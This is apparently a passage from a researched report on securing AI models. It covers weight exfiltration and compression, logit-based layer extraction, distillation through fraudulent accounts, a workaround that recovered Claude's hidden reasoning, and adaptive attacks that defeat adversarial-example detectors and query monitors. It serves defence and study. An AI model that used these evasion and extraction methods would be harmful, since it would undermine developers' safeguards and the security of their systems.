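Thieves could realistically shrink the file of weights to a quarter of its size, since models still work fairly well when engineers round each weight from 16 bits to 4. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that thieves could go much further. Ordinary compression must produce a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged one and repair it later with some retraining.

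They shrank a model with 1.5 billion weights to about a fourteenth of its size and retrained it on roughly 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. Its score on a standard multiple-choice exam fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was shrunk to about a tenth of its size, though it had far less retraining. The claim that larger models might shrink a hundredfold is based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-weight model matched the originals. The researchers didn't fully test whether that compressed model still worked, so the table's last column is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

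They also modelled a thief who hides pieces of a model the size of GPT-4 in a public service's ordinary traffic. Under their assumptions, copying the uncompressed model out of a text-only service would take about 16 years, and a copy 32 times smaller would take about six months. If the service also sent out images, the uncompressed model would take about four months and the compressed copy about four days. With a 0.1% chance of detection each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing the text-only transfer from well under 1% to about 83%. That daily chance is a guess, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that a more active thief is easier to catch.

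The first of the three defences tested, making the weights harder to compress, added only 3–10% to their compressed size. The second, constantly rearranging the weights so that pieces taken at different times wouldn't fit together, partly failed against an adaptive attacker who could realign them. The most promising was a hidden mark recording where and when a copy was in use. It took a tenth of a second to add and survived further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it were not tested. The mark doesn't prevent theft, and the owner must obtain the stolen weights to read it.

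### Why strict limits are hard to apply

RAND's limits would be hard for a popular service to meet. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives about 30 kilobytes of text a day. If a site with a one-terabyte model could send out only 50 gigabytes a year, it could serve only about 4,600 such users. This may explain why RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data, with some seeing little harm to legitimate use and others severe harm.

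Developers can loosen the constraint by compressing the text they send, because text shrinks much more than weights do. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests keeping the most capable model behind a weaker one, which would send it short questions and write the full answers itself. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking the model's outputs for signs of theft and releasing a message only in response to an outside request.

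In 2025, Anthropic called its own limits on outgoing traffic "preliminary". They served partly to detect theft, blocking traffic when unusual volumes suggested one was under way. The company expected to lower the limits until even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to finish copying the weights before being detected.

These measures don't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so RAND's higher security levels also include disabling USB ports and banning personal devices near the servers.

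### What the restrictions cost

RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would harm productivity, collaboration and company culture. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings needs full access to the weights, so it can't run behind the narrow interfaces. The restrictions therefore slow some safety research. Sensitive actions wait for a security review, and permissions expire and need renewing. Level 3 also calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger.

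The loss of trust is harder to estimate. Under level 3, staff know that the company monitors how they use the weights, and it may warn them that it will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. Level 4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. These measures could deter theft but also make honest staff feel like suspects.

Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for lost research time, but it reports that limiting outgoing data forced the company to work out where its data was going, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the Financial Times report, warns that stronger security could cost the developers dearly. The specialists surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated access control and the management of keys to weights as highly important but hard to improve on a small budget, much as they rated confidential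 computing.

### Known leaks

Few leaks of model weights are publicly known. RAND counts one definite case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

This short list is weak evidence that weights are safe. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

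A rival that steals research know-how, such as a better training method, might not need the weights, though it would still have to pay for the training. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* examines this kind of theft. A brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the know-how, so limiting outgoing data offers little protection.

### Models with published weights

Restricting access to a model's weights is pointless if anyone can download them, so RAND leaves such models out of its scheme. The company with the email assistant has no reason to guard the original file it downloaded. But it should protect the version it trained on company correspondence, because that version might reveal some of the correspondence.

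*The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It* (Maor, 2026) lists lower costs, data privacy and greater control as reasons companies choose models with published weights. A company that runs such a model on its own machines can, for example, process its mail without sending it to the developer. Publishing the weights also lets outside researchers study a model directly, and most methods for finding backdoors work best, or only, with access to the weights.

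The argument for restricting access to model weights is that publishing them gives everyone what a thief would gain. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) states the main objections to publication in its title. After publication, the developer can't cut off an abusive user or make anyone replace a flawed version. If published models soon match the best restricted ones, restriction mainly delays wider access to those capabilities, though the delay may be useful for preparing defences.

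RAND recommends restricting access to a model's weights only if the model's risks justify it. For a model with little potential for serious harm, secrecy mostly protects the developer's income, and the benefits of publishing could easily outweigh that. The case for restriction is much stronger for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because a developer who withholds the weights can still release them later, while one who releases them can't undo it.

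## Restricting who can query a model and what it returns

A developer that keeps a model's weights secret still has to let customers use the model, and every answer reveals a little about how it works. With enough answers, an attacker can train an imitation of the model or find inputs that fool it. Developers try to prevent this by returning less information with each answer and by limiting who can send queries and how many they can send.

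### What an attacker learns from one answer

Suppose the company with the email assistant also uses an image classifier to check invoices for forgery. Suppliers upload their invoices through a website, which could show the classifier's result in more or less detail.

| What the website shows | Example | What a forger learns |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | "Forged" | Whether this version gets through |
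| Label with confidence | "Forged, 90%" | Also how close it came |
| Probability of every label | "Forged 90%, damaged 7%, genuine 3%" | Also which wrong answer is easiest to reach |

Seeing the model's confidence helps a forger a lot. Suppose the model gives a fake invoice a 90% probability of being forged, and the website accepts any invoice below 50%. The forger divides the image into ten regions and can make each one slightly lighter or slightly darker. In every region, one change lowers the probability by 5 percentage points and the other raises it by 5, but the forger doesn't know which is which.

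If the website shows the probability, the forger lightens one region at a time. An answer of 85% means lightening that region helps, and 95% means darkening it would. After ten queries the forger knows the right change for every region, and an eleventh query with all ten changes returns 40%.

If the website shows only the label, all of those first ten queries return "forged". Even nine right changes and one wrong one leave the probability at 50%, so only one of the 1,024 possible combinations works. A forger trying them in random order would need about 512 queries on average.

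A developer who wants to give users some indication of the model's confidence can round the score or add noise to it. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, describe this as an easy defence against attacks that rely on scores. If the website showed "high", "medium" or "low" instead of a percentage, the forger would see "high" after every change.

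The gap is smaller in practice than in this example, because attackers who see only labels don't guess at random. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested both kinds of attack on the same photographs. Successful attacks took an average of 173 queries with one method that used scores and 1,006 with one that used only labels. The comparison is rough because the two methods set different kinds of limits on how much a photograph could be changed.

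### Label-only attacks and substitute models

An attacker who sees only labels can start from an image that the model accepts and gradually move it towards the one he wants to use. For example, some blend of a genuine invoice and a forged one lies on the boundary between "genuine" and "forged". Ten queries, each halving the range, locate that point to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images. The attacker then uses most of his queries to test tiny changes around the point and learn which way the boundary runs.

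Lee and colleagues needed about 20,000–24,000 queries per image with one common label-only attack on undefended classifiers, and 30,000–35,000 with another. Sending that many by hand would be laborious, but a program sending one query per second could send 24,000 in under seven hours.

An attacker can also use a transfer attack, which requires almost no queries to the target. He builds or downloads a substitute model, uses its gradients to create an adversarial example, and sends only the finished example to the target, so limiting queries doesn't stop him. But Lee and colleagues point out that the substitute's training data has to resemble the target's closely, and that imitating a complicated model takes a lot of computing. Both requirements are easier to meet if the target is based on a published model. The company adapted its email assistant from a model that anyone can download, so an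 attacker could develop his example on the original.

### The extraction of a layer from OpenAI's models

Language models can return more than a label. At each step, a model calculates a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. At the start of 2024, OpenAI let customers see the probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Customers could also use a setting called logit bias to make chosen tokens more or less likely.

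Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used these two features to copy the last layer of some of OpenAI's models. Nobody had previously extracted exact weights from a commercial language model. The last layer is a table of weights, W. The model represents the text so far as a list of h internal numbers, g, and multiplies the two:

logits = W · g

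The vocabulary is much larger than h. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, had a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, while h is typically a few thousand. Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, anyone with two different lists could construct every other list by combining them, however large the vocabulary. So an attacker can collect answers to different prompts until new ones are always combinations of old ones. The number of independent answers is h, the model's width. A standard calculation then recovers W, except that an unknown h × h matrix G scrambles its columns:

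recovered layer = W · G

OpenAI didn't publish complete lists of logits, so the researchers reconstructed them. In each query, they used logit bias to push four chosen tokens into the top five, alongside a fixed token for comparison, and then subtracted the bias to get the four tokens' logits.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
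| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The practical damage was small, because one layer does not work as a model on its own and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it.

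OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper doesn't specify the changes but describes several options. A provider could remove logit bias, replace it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refuse any query that combines it with probabilities. OpenAI had similarly stopped customers in 2023 from combining probabilities with a setting that repeated their prompt.

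Hiding the probabilities alone would not have been enough. While logit bias remained available, an attacker could raise a token's bias until the model output that token, then work out the logit from the bias required. This took 3.7 to 10 queries per logit instead of 0.25, or about 15 to 40 times as many. Attacking the cheapest model in the table would still be affordable.

### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

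A competitor doesn't need a model's exact weights if an imitation is good enough. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects when other companies covertly distil Claude, its family of language models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (each a query and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* describes later campaigns by seven developers.

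| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May–July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May–July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
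| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The February figures add up to about 16.6 million, matching the total. The Alibaba figures are also plausible. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US lawmakers in June that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The September figure covers some of the same weeks, so the two shouldn't be added together. If both counts measure the same kind of traffic, Alibaba must have averaged at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports.

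The numbers of accounts are harder to reconcile. The June letter mentions more than 25,000. The September report describes two main pools and gives a size for only one, nearly 5,000.

Only Anthropic has the logs, so outsiders can't check these figures, and the company has a commercial interest in restricting its rivals. It says it identified the three developers named in February from network addresses, data attached to their requests and the infrastructure they used, and that in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

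None of the three developers named in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, attributed the accusation against Alibaba to American anxiety about losing technological dominance and said the whole industry uses distillation (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is right about distillation, but that doesn't answer the charge that Alibaba used fraudulent accounts.

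The US government has sided with Anthropic. A September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the core of their strategy. Some of its details look wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that by mid-September China was threatening countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models.

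It is less clear how much the copying helped. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these developers collected, but it gives no measurements.

### Hiding the model's reasoning

Many of the campaigns tried to collect the reasoning Claude produces before an answer, because it is especially useful for training another model. Anthropic had already stopped returning the raw reasoning and instead sent customers a coded reference to it, which Anthropic's servers could look up if the conversation continued. Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to make Claude turn the reference back into the full text.

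Another developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method of extracting the reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the developer then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. A defence that blocks nearly every method may therefore do little against someone who can test thousands and reuse those that work.

Anthropic has made Claude summarise its reasoning so that a stolen transcript is less useful. Since releasing its Fable 5.1 model, it has also prevented new accounts on its developer interface from editing the part of a conversation that comes before the reasoning.

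### Rate limits, identity checks and regional bans

A rate limit caps the number of queries an account can send in a given time. This works against someone with one account, but copiers spread their queries across many accounts. The June figures for Alibaba come to about 26 exchanges per account per day. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. A limit low enough to stop such traffic would make Claude useless to most paying customers.

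These requests were also hard to recognise as copying because real people had written them. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model, but Moonshot passed Claude's answers back to them and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

Per-account limits can still make large-scale querying harder. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from a little over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. With a daily cap of 50 per account, it would have needed 60,000 accounts to send as many. That is a serious obstacle, though one reseller was already running more than 20,000 accounts at once.

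Identity checks are meant to make each new account expensive. Anthropic requires them when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans accounts that fail. It also bans commercial use of Claude in China and by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Resellers get around both measures. Uren describes a market where some suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and others make fake identity documents. If those fail, agents travel to poor countries and recruit people to pass the checks in person.

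Intermediaries called transfer stations forward customers' queries to Claude and hide their origin. The stations charge as much as 70–90% less than the official price, partly because they use free trial credits and share one subscription among several people. Some also sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. A developer that buys these records can distil Claude without querying it, so restricting the developer's own accounts won't prevent this.

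Uren expects the US government to have little effect on this market because many people besides AI developers pay for it. Penalties for particular companies seem more promising to him, but they could damage relations between the US and China. To avoid such damage, the US government held off in June on adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to a trade blacklist.

### Stronger models for vetted users

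A developer can also offer its most capable model only to users it has vetted, and a weaker or more restricted one to everyone else. Anthropic doesn't offer Mythos 5 to the general public, and by September the company had seen no attempts to distil the model. This is encouraging but weak evidence that vetting would work for a model with millions of users, because a small group is much easier to vet.

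Restrictions within a public model can also make its abilities harder to copy. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, which Zhipu's staff thought had weaker safeguards. One developer's restrictions may therefore just move the copying to a competitor's model, which is a reason for companies to share information about suspicious accounts.

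### Detectors that look for similar queries

An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends many nearly identical queries. Some detectors therefore store past queries and look for suspicious sequences, instead of checking each input separately.

Blacklight, a well-known detector for images, rounds each image's pixel values, cuts the image into segments and hashes each one. It rejects any image that shares too many hashes with an earlier one. Because it compares each image with everyone's past queries, an attacker can't evade it by opening more accounts. When Feng and colleagues tested six standard attacks on it, none succeeded.

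The researchers then adapted the attacks to exploit rejections, each of which helps an attacker work out how similar two queries can be before Blacklight rejects one. The adapted attacks used early rejections to find that limit, then made the remaining queries just different enough to get through. The researchers tested Blacklight and two other detectors that reject queries, and on every dataset at least one adapted attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. Changing the detectors' settings didn't solve the problem. The additional queries would have cost an attacker only $1 to $18 at commercial prices.

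Making the detector more sensitive causes false alarms, because harmless images can also be very similar to each other. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Blacklight at its recommended settings flagged 196 of 200 sequences of ordinary stills from fixed cameras.

Their own detector adds a second check by looking for a pattern in the model's confidence from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, which tends to produce a pattern that successive stills from a camera don't. In one test, the detector caught all 200 attack sequences and flagged none of 600 harmless ones.

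Lee and colleagues also tried two of the 2023 adaptive attacks on the part of their detector that measures similarity. They used 20 images from each of two collections, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But the same attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on the smaller images, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded 82% and 98% of the time with only a few thousand queries on average. The attacks in the newer test may therefore have been weaker. Lee and colleagues also left out the adaptive attacks that use scores, which included some of the most successful in 2023, and didn't design a new attack to get past their second check. The detector reduces false alarms, but its resistance to adaptive attackers is still uncertain.

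*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) links each query to the most similar earlier one and examines the resulting network. Its peer reviewers concluded that it gives robust protection against both standard and adaptive attacks.

Developers use a broader version of this idea against distillation. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, but Anthropic treats it as suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Resellers respond by mixing these requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate for its detectors, so outsiders can't tell how many legitimate customers the detectors flag.

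The three US agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This could spoil the copiers' training data without revealing that the provider has noticed them. But a legitimate customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers and not know why. The agencies also report that copiers already check the quality of the answers they collect to detect such alterations.

### How much time restrictions gain

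Restricting access to a model also does little against people who can get what they need from another one. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to restricted ones. The centre said the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

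Open models are close behind restricted ones. Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates from benchmark scores that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cyber capabilities, where restrictions probably matter most.

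A developer that restricts a dangerous ability can expect to delay wide access to it by months rather than years. Restrictions might lengthen the delay by making distillation harder. The US agencies say Moonshot trained an earlier Kimi model, K3, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but nobody has published a measurement of how far behind Kimi would be without that data.

### What legitimate users and researchers lose

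Hiding outputs removes useful features. Customers use logit bias to keep a model's answers within a fixed format, or to imitate the effects of further training without paying for it. Confidence scores help people decide which answers to check. For example, an accounts clerk might treat an invoice differently if a classifier gave it a 99% probability of being forged rather than 51%. The clerk's company could show the score to the clerk and only the label to the supplier, but a provider that sells to the public often can't tell which customers have a legitimate use for the scores.

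Lohn noted in 2020 that limiting queries is unattractive to a company that earns money from each one. Detectors that compare everyone's queries have to store them, or at least their hashes, which creates a privacy risk. Regional bans exclude people who have nothing to do with distillation, such as the professors, students and hobbyists who use China's resellers, which may record and sell their conversations. For a time in 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Uren thinks these probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models.

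Independent researchers are especially likely to look like attackers. To measure how well a model resists small changes to its input, a researcher has to send thousands of nearly identical queries, the pattern a sequence detector is built to flag. Someone studying how a model reasons may ask for the reasoning that a provider is trying to hide. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters exploited these routes most often, and honest applicants now face the same checks.

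Providers can solve part of the problem by giving researchers special permission. Carlini and colleagues attacked only five OpenAI models because those were the only commercial models for which they could get permission in advance. They also deleted the data they had extracted. If a provider refuses, researchers can study an open model instead, but they may miss flaws that exist only in the restricted one.

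## Detecting adversarial images

Detectors that compare queries can't catch someone who prepares an altered invoice on a substitute model and sends only the finished image. The invoice website then has to assess that image without related queries to compare it with. To stop the attack, either the classifier must be robust enough to label the image correctly, or a separate check must flag it and pass it to a clerk.

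Researchers first concentrated on labelling adversarial images correctly. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), no defence had managed this by 2017, and the difficulty led researchers to try flagging the images instead. Flagging looked easier because a detector only has to detect that an attacker changed the image, without working out what it showed before.

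### Three kinds of detector

Some detectors are separate neural networks that learn from examples to tell altered images from ordinary ones. Their input may be the image itself or the activity in the classifier's inner layers. A variant instead adds an "altered" label to the classifier's own list.

Statistical detectors measure how unusual an image is. One compares the classifier's internal response to a new image with its responses to training images that have the same label, and flags the new image if few of those responses are similar. Others use principal component analysis to break an image down into a sum of standard patterns, then check whether it relies on patterns that vary little among ordinary images.

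The last kind of detector alters the image or the classifier and checks whether the label changes. It might blur the image, or run the classifier 30 times with different parts randomly switched off. An ordinary image should keep its label, but an adversarial example may not, because the attacker has often pushed it only just over the boundary between two labels.

### The 2017 test of ten detectors

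Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers. Three used a second neural network, five used statistical tests, and two blurred the image or randomly switched off parts of the network. They ran the tests on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of ten kinds of things, such as trucks and horses). They attacked each detector assuming up to three different levels of knowledge about how it worked.

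| Attacker's knowledge | Knows which kind of detector is present | Can see the detector's weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Limited | Yes, and how its owner trained it | No |
| Perfect | Yes | Yes |

The detector that adds an "altered" label works far better when the attacker doesn't know about it. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of such attacks. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack method at the classifier with the extra label, every attack succeeded.

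The attacker had to change the images only slightly more to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner measured the distance between two images by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The average distance needed to fool the classifier rose from 2.05 without the detector to 2.26 with it. If the attacker spread the change evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, each pixel would move by about 8% of the range from black to white instead of 7%.

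On the photographs, this detector and a similar one did badly even against an attacker unaware of them. When they caught 70% of attacks, they also wrongly flagged 40% of ordinary images. A company that received 1,000 invoices a day, two of them altered, would have to check about 400 harmless ones by hand and would still miss an altered one roughly every other day.

The table compares four of the ten detectors.

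| Detector | Images | Caught, attacker unaware | Caught, attacker targets it | Average distance without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "altered" label | Digits | 98.5% | None | 2.05, 2.26 |
| Second network that reads the image | Digits | 98% | None | 2.05, 2.31 |
| Second network that reads inner layers | Photographs | 81%, with 28% false positives | None | 0.17, 0.23 |
| Random switching-off | Digits | 75% | About 2% | 2.05, 3.68 |
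| Random switching-off | Photographs | 95% | About 2% | About 0.2, 1.1 |

Random switching-off was the strongest of the ten. The attacker had to change the photographs about five times as much, although people still couldn't see the changes. On the digits, the changes were almost visible.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker did not try to evade them. Many of the designers had tested only weak attacks. The network that reads inner layers caught 99% of examples made with two simple methods, but Carlini and Wagner's stronger method reduced this to the 81% in the table.

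One statistical detector relied on a quirk of the digit collection. The digits sit in the middle of the image, so the border pixels are nearly always black. Typical attacks lightened those pixels slightly, which the detector picked up. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone. The detector found no difference between the original and adversarial photographs, which have no such border.

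Other statistical tests also failed on the photographs. A test for whether two sets of images come from the same source couldn't distinguish 10,000 altered photographs from ordinary ones. The detector that compares the network's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images scored the altered version as more typical than the original in 80% of cases. Carlini and Wagner concluded that researchers knew of no property that reliably separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

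Keeping the detector's weights secret added little protection. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker half of the training data to build a substitute for the model with the extra label. Adversarial examples made on the substitute fooled the real model 98% of the time, at an average distance of 5.3. The same kind of attack on a model with no detector also succeeded 98% of the time, at a distance of 5.1. An attacker who couldn't see the model's weights had to make larger changes, but the detector accounted for very little of the increase.

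### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

An attacker who can see the weights treats the detector as one more condition for the image to meet. The attack searches for an altered image x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′))

The first term is the squared distance from the original image x, which keeps the change small. The term ℓ falls to zero once the classifier gives the label the attacker wants, and ℓ₂ falls to zero once the detector accepts the image. The number c sets the weight of these two terms relative to the first.

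The attacker computes the gradient of the sum, changes every pixel slightly to lower the sum, and repeats. The attack program tries a range of values for c, because a value that is too small keeps the image close to the original but leaves its label unchanged, while one that is too large changes the image more than necessary.

For the detector with the extra label, the attacker doesn't need ℓ₂. "Altered" is just another label, so an attack that makes the classifier score "genuine" above every other label also gets past the detector. Blurring is also easy to defeat. The attacker treats the blur as the first layer of the classifier and attacks the two together. Carlini and Wagner found that this required no larger change to the image than attacking the classifier alone.

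Choosing the terms can take skill. Carlini and Wagner's first targeted attack on random switching-off failed. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, and would have seemed a fairly good defence if they had stopped there. Its score varied too widely for the search to find a good value of c, so they dropped the score and looked for an image that would get the desired label from many copies of the classifier at once, each with different parts switched off. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

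Carlini and Wagner recommended that designers test a detector against the strongest known attacks, including attacks by someone who knows how it works. They also recommended testing on more than the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits and publishing the code. They asked designers to report the share of attacks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%, because a single accuracy figure can hide many false alarms.

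### Why a robust detector would also give a robust classifier

The 2017 tests did not rule out a much better detector. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that building one would amount to solving much of the original problem of labelling altered images correctly.

A detector is robust at distance ε for a particular image if it accepts the unaltered image and labels it correctly, and if it either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance ε. Anyone with such a detector can, by the theorem, build a classifier that never rejects anything and correctly labels every altered version within ε/2, though this classifier may be extremely slow.

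The classifier first runs the detector on an image. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the original for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

Suppose an invoice were a single number instead of an image. One genuine invoice is the number 10, and the detector is robust at distance 4. The detector therefore labels 10 as genuine, and it either labels as genuine or rejects every other number from 6 to 14.

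An attacker moves the invoice from 10 to 12, and the detector rejects it. The slow classifier searches everything within 2 of 12, from 10 to 14. It is certain to find a point that the detector accepts, because that range includes the original invoice at 10. It also can't pick up a wrong label, because the whole range is between 6 and 14, so it answers "genuine".

The guarantee covers only half the distance because the search can fail when the attacker moves the invoice further. If the invoice were at 13, the search would run from 11 to 15, missing the original at 10 and including points beyond 14, where the detector may give a wrong label.

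The same argument works for real images. Let x be the original, x′ the altered image, and z any accepted image that the search finds. The triangle inequality says that going from x to z directly is never longer than going by way of x′:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, z) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So z is within ε of x, and the detector accepts no misclassified image within that distance. The search always finds an image that the detector accepts, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of x′. The slow classifier can therefore fail only on images for which the detector wasn't robust.

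Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over noisy lines. A code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

### What published detectors implied

The theorem gives a quick way to check whether a claim about a new detector is plausible. Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about the CIFAR-10 images. The first is that a classifier labels 90% of images correctly when an attacker can change every colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Experts would doubt this, because the best such classifier at the time managed about 79%. The second is that a detector handles 90% of images correctly when the attacker can change each value by up to 8 steps. By the theorem, the second claim implies the first, although it sounds less remarkable. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting classifier would be fast.

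Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For most, he added up the detector's false-positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate, and counted everything else as handled correctly. This estimate is cautious because it can count the same image as an error more than once. Even so, 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any that researchers had built with comparable data.

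For example, a detector that Miller and colleagues published in 2019 appeared to handle at least 75% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy under attack at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. None of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. It is much more likely that the detectors were weaker than they seemed. Other researchers later broke several of them.

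Most of the 12 detectors looked so strong because their designers had tested them only against fixed attacks that did not try to evade them. But an adaptive test can also mislead if the attack is poor. Raghuram and colleagues reported in 2021 that their detector missed at most 5% of adaptive attacks on handwritten digits, with a false-positive rate of up to 20%. Their test allowed changes of up to 8.9, much more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace a 3 with an ordinary 8, which no detector could identify as an attack, but the attack they used evidently did not do this.

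The exceptions were two 2019 detectors, one by Roth and colleagues and one by Jha and colleagues. Their claims were modest enough to be compatible with the best classifiers, but this doesn't show that the detectors worked.

### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the proof is far too slow to use. Its search is trivial in one dimension, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values, and trying only two options for each would mean checking 2^3,072 images, a number with more than 900 digits. A good detector might therefore exist even if nobody can build a fast classifier that is equally good.

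Tramèr thinks this is unlikely. Nobody knows how to make a classifier more robust by giving it more computing time for each image, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of training data is the bigger obstacle. Robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 can already label all of their training images correctly under attack, but they fail on images outside the training set.

Detection can still be useful, because the theorem allows a detector to withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. A second theorem in the paper shows that a robust classifier can always be turned into such a detector, though again a slow one. Systems with proven guarantees fit this pattern closely. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4 steps, and one detector had 37% for changes of up to 8.

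All of this assumes that the size of a change behaves like a distance. That assumption fails for a sticker on a stop sign if size means the number of adjacent pixels the sticker covers. Two small stickers in opposite corners are each a small change, but a single sticker covering both corners would be very large, so the triangle inequality doesn't hold. The theorem also has little relevance to a forger who draws a new invoice, or to detectors for language models, since an attacker who hides instructions in an email doesn't need to keep the text close to some original.

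A detector that catches 95% of standard attacks may be worth having as one of several defences against attackers who don't adapt to it.

### The records for robust classification

The theorem ties detectors to classifiers, so progress on classifiers indicates how good a detector could plausibly be. The main method is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Attacking each image in ten steps, as is common for CIFAR-10, makes a round of training take about nine times as much computation.

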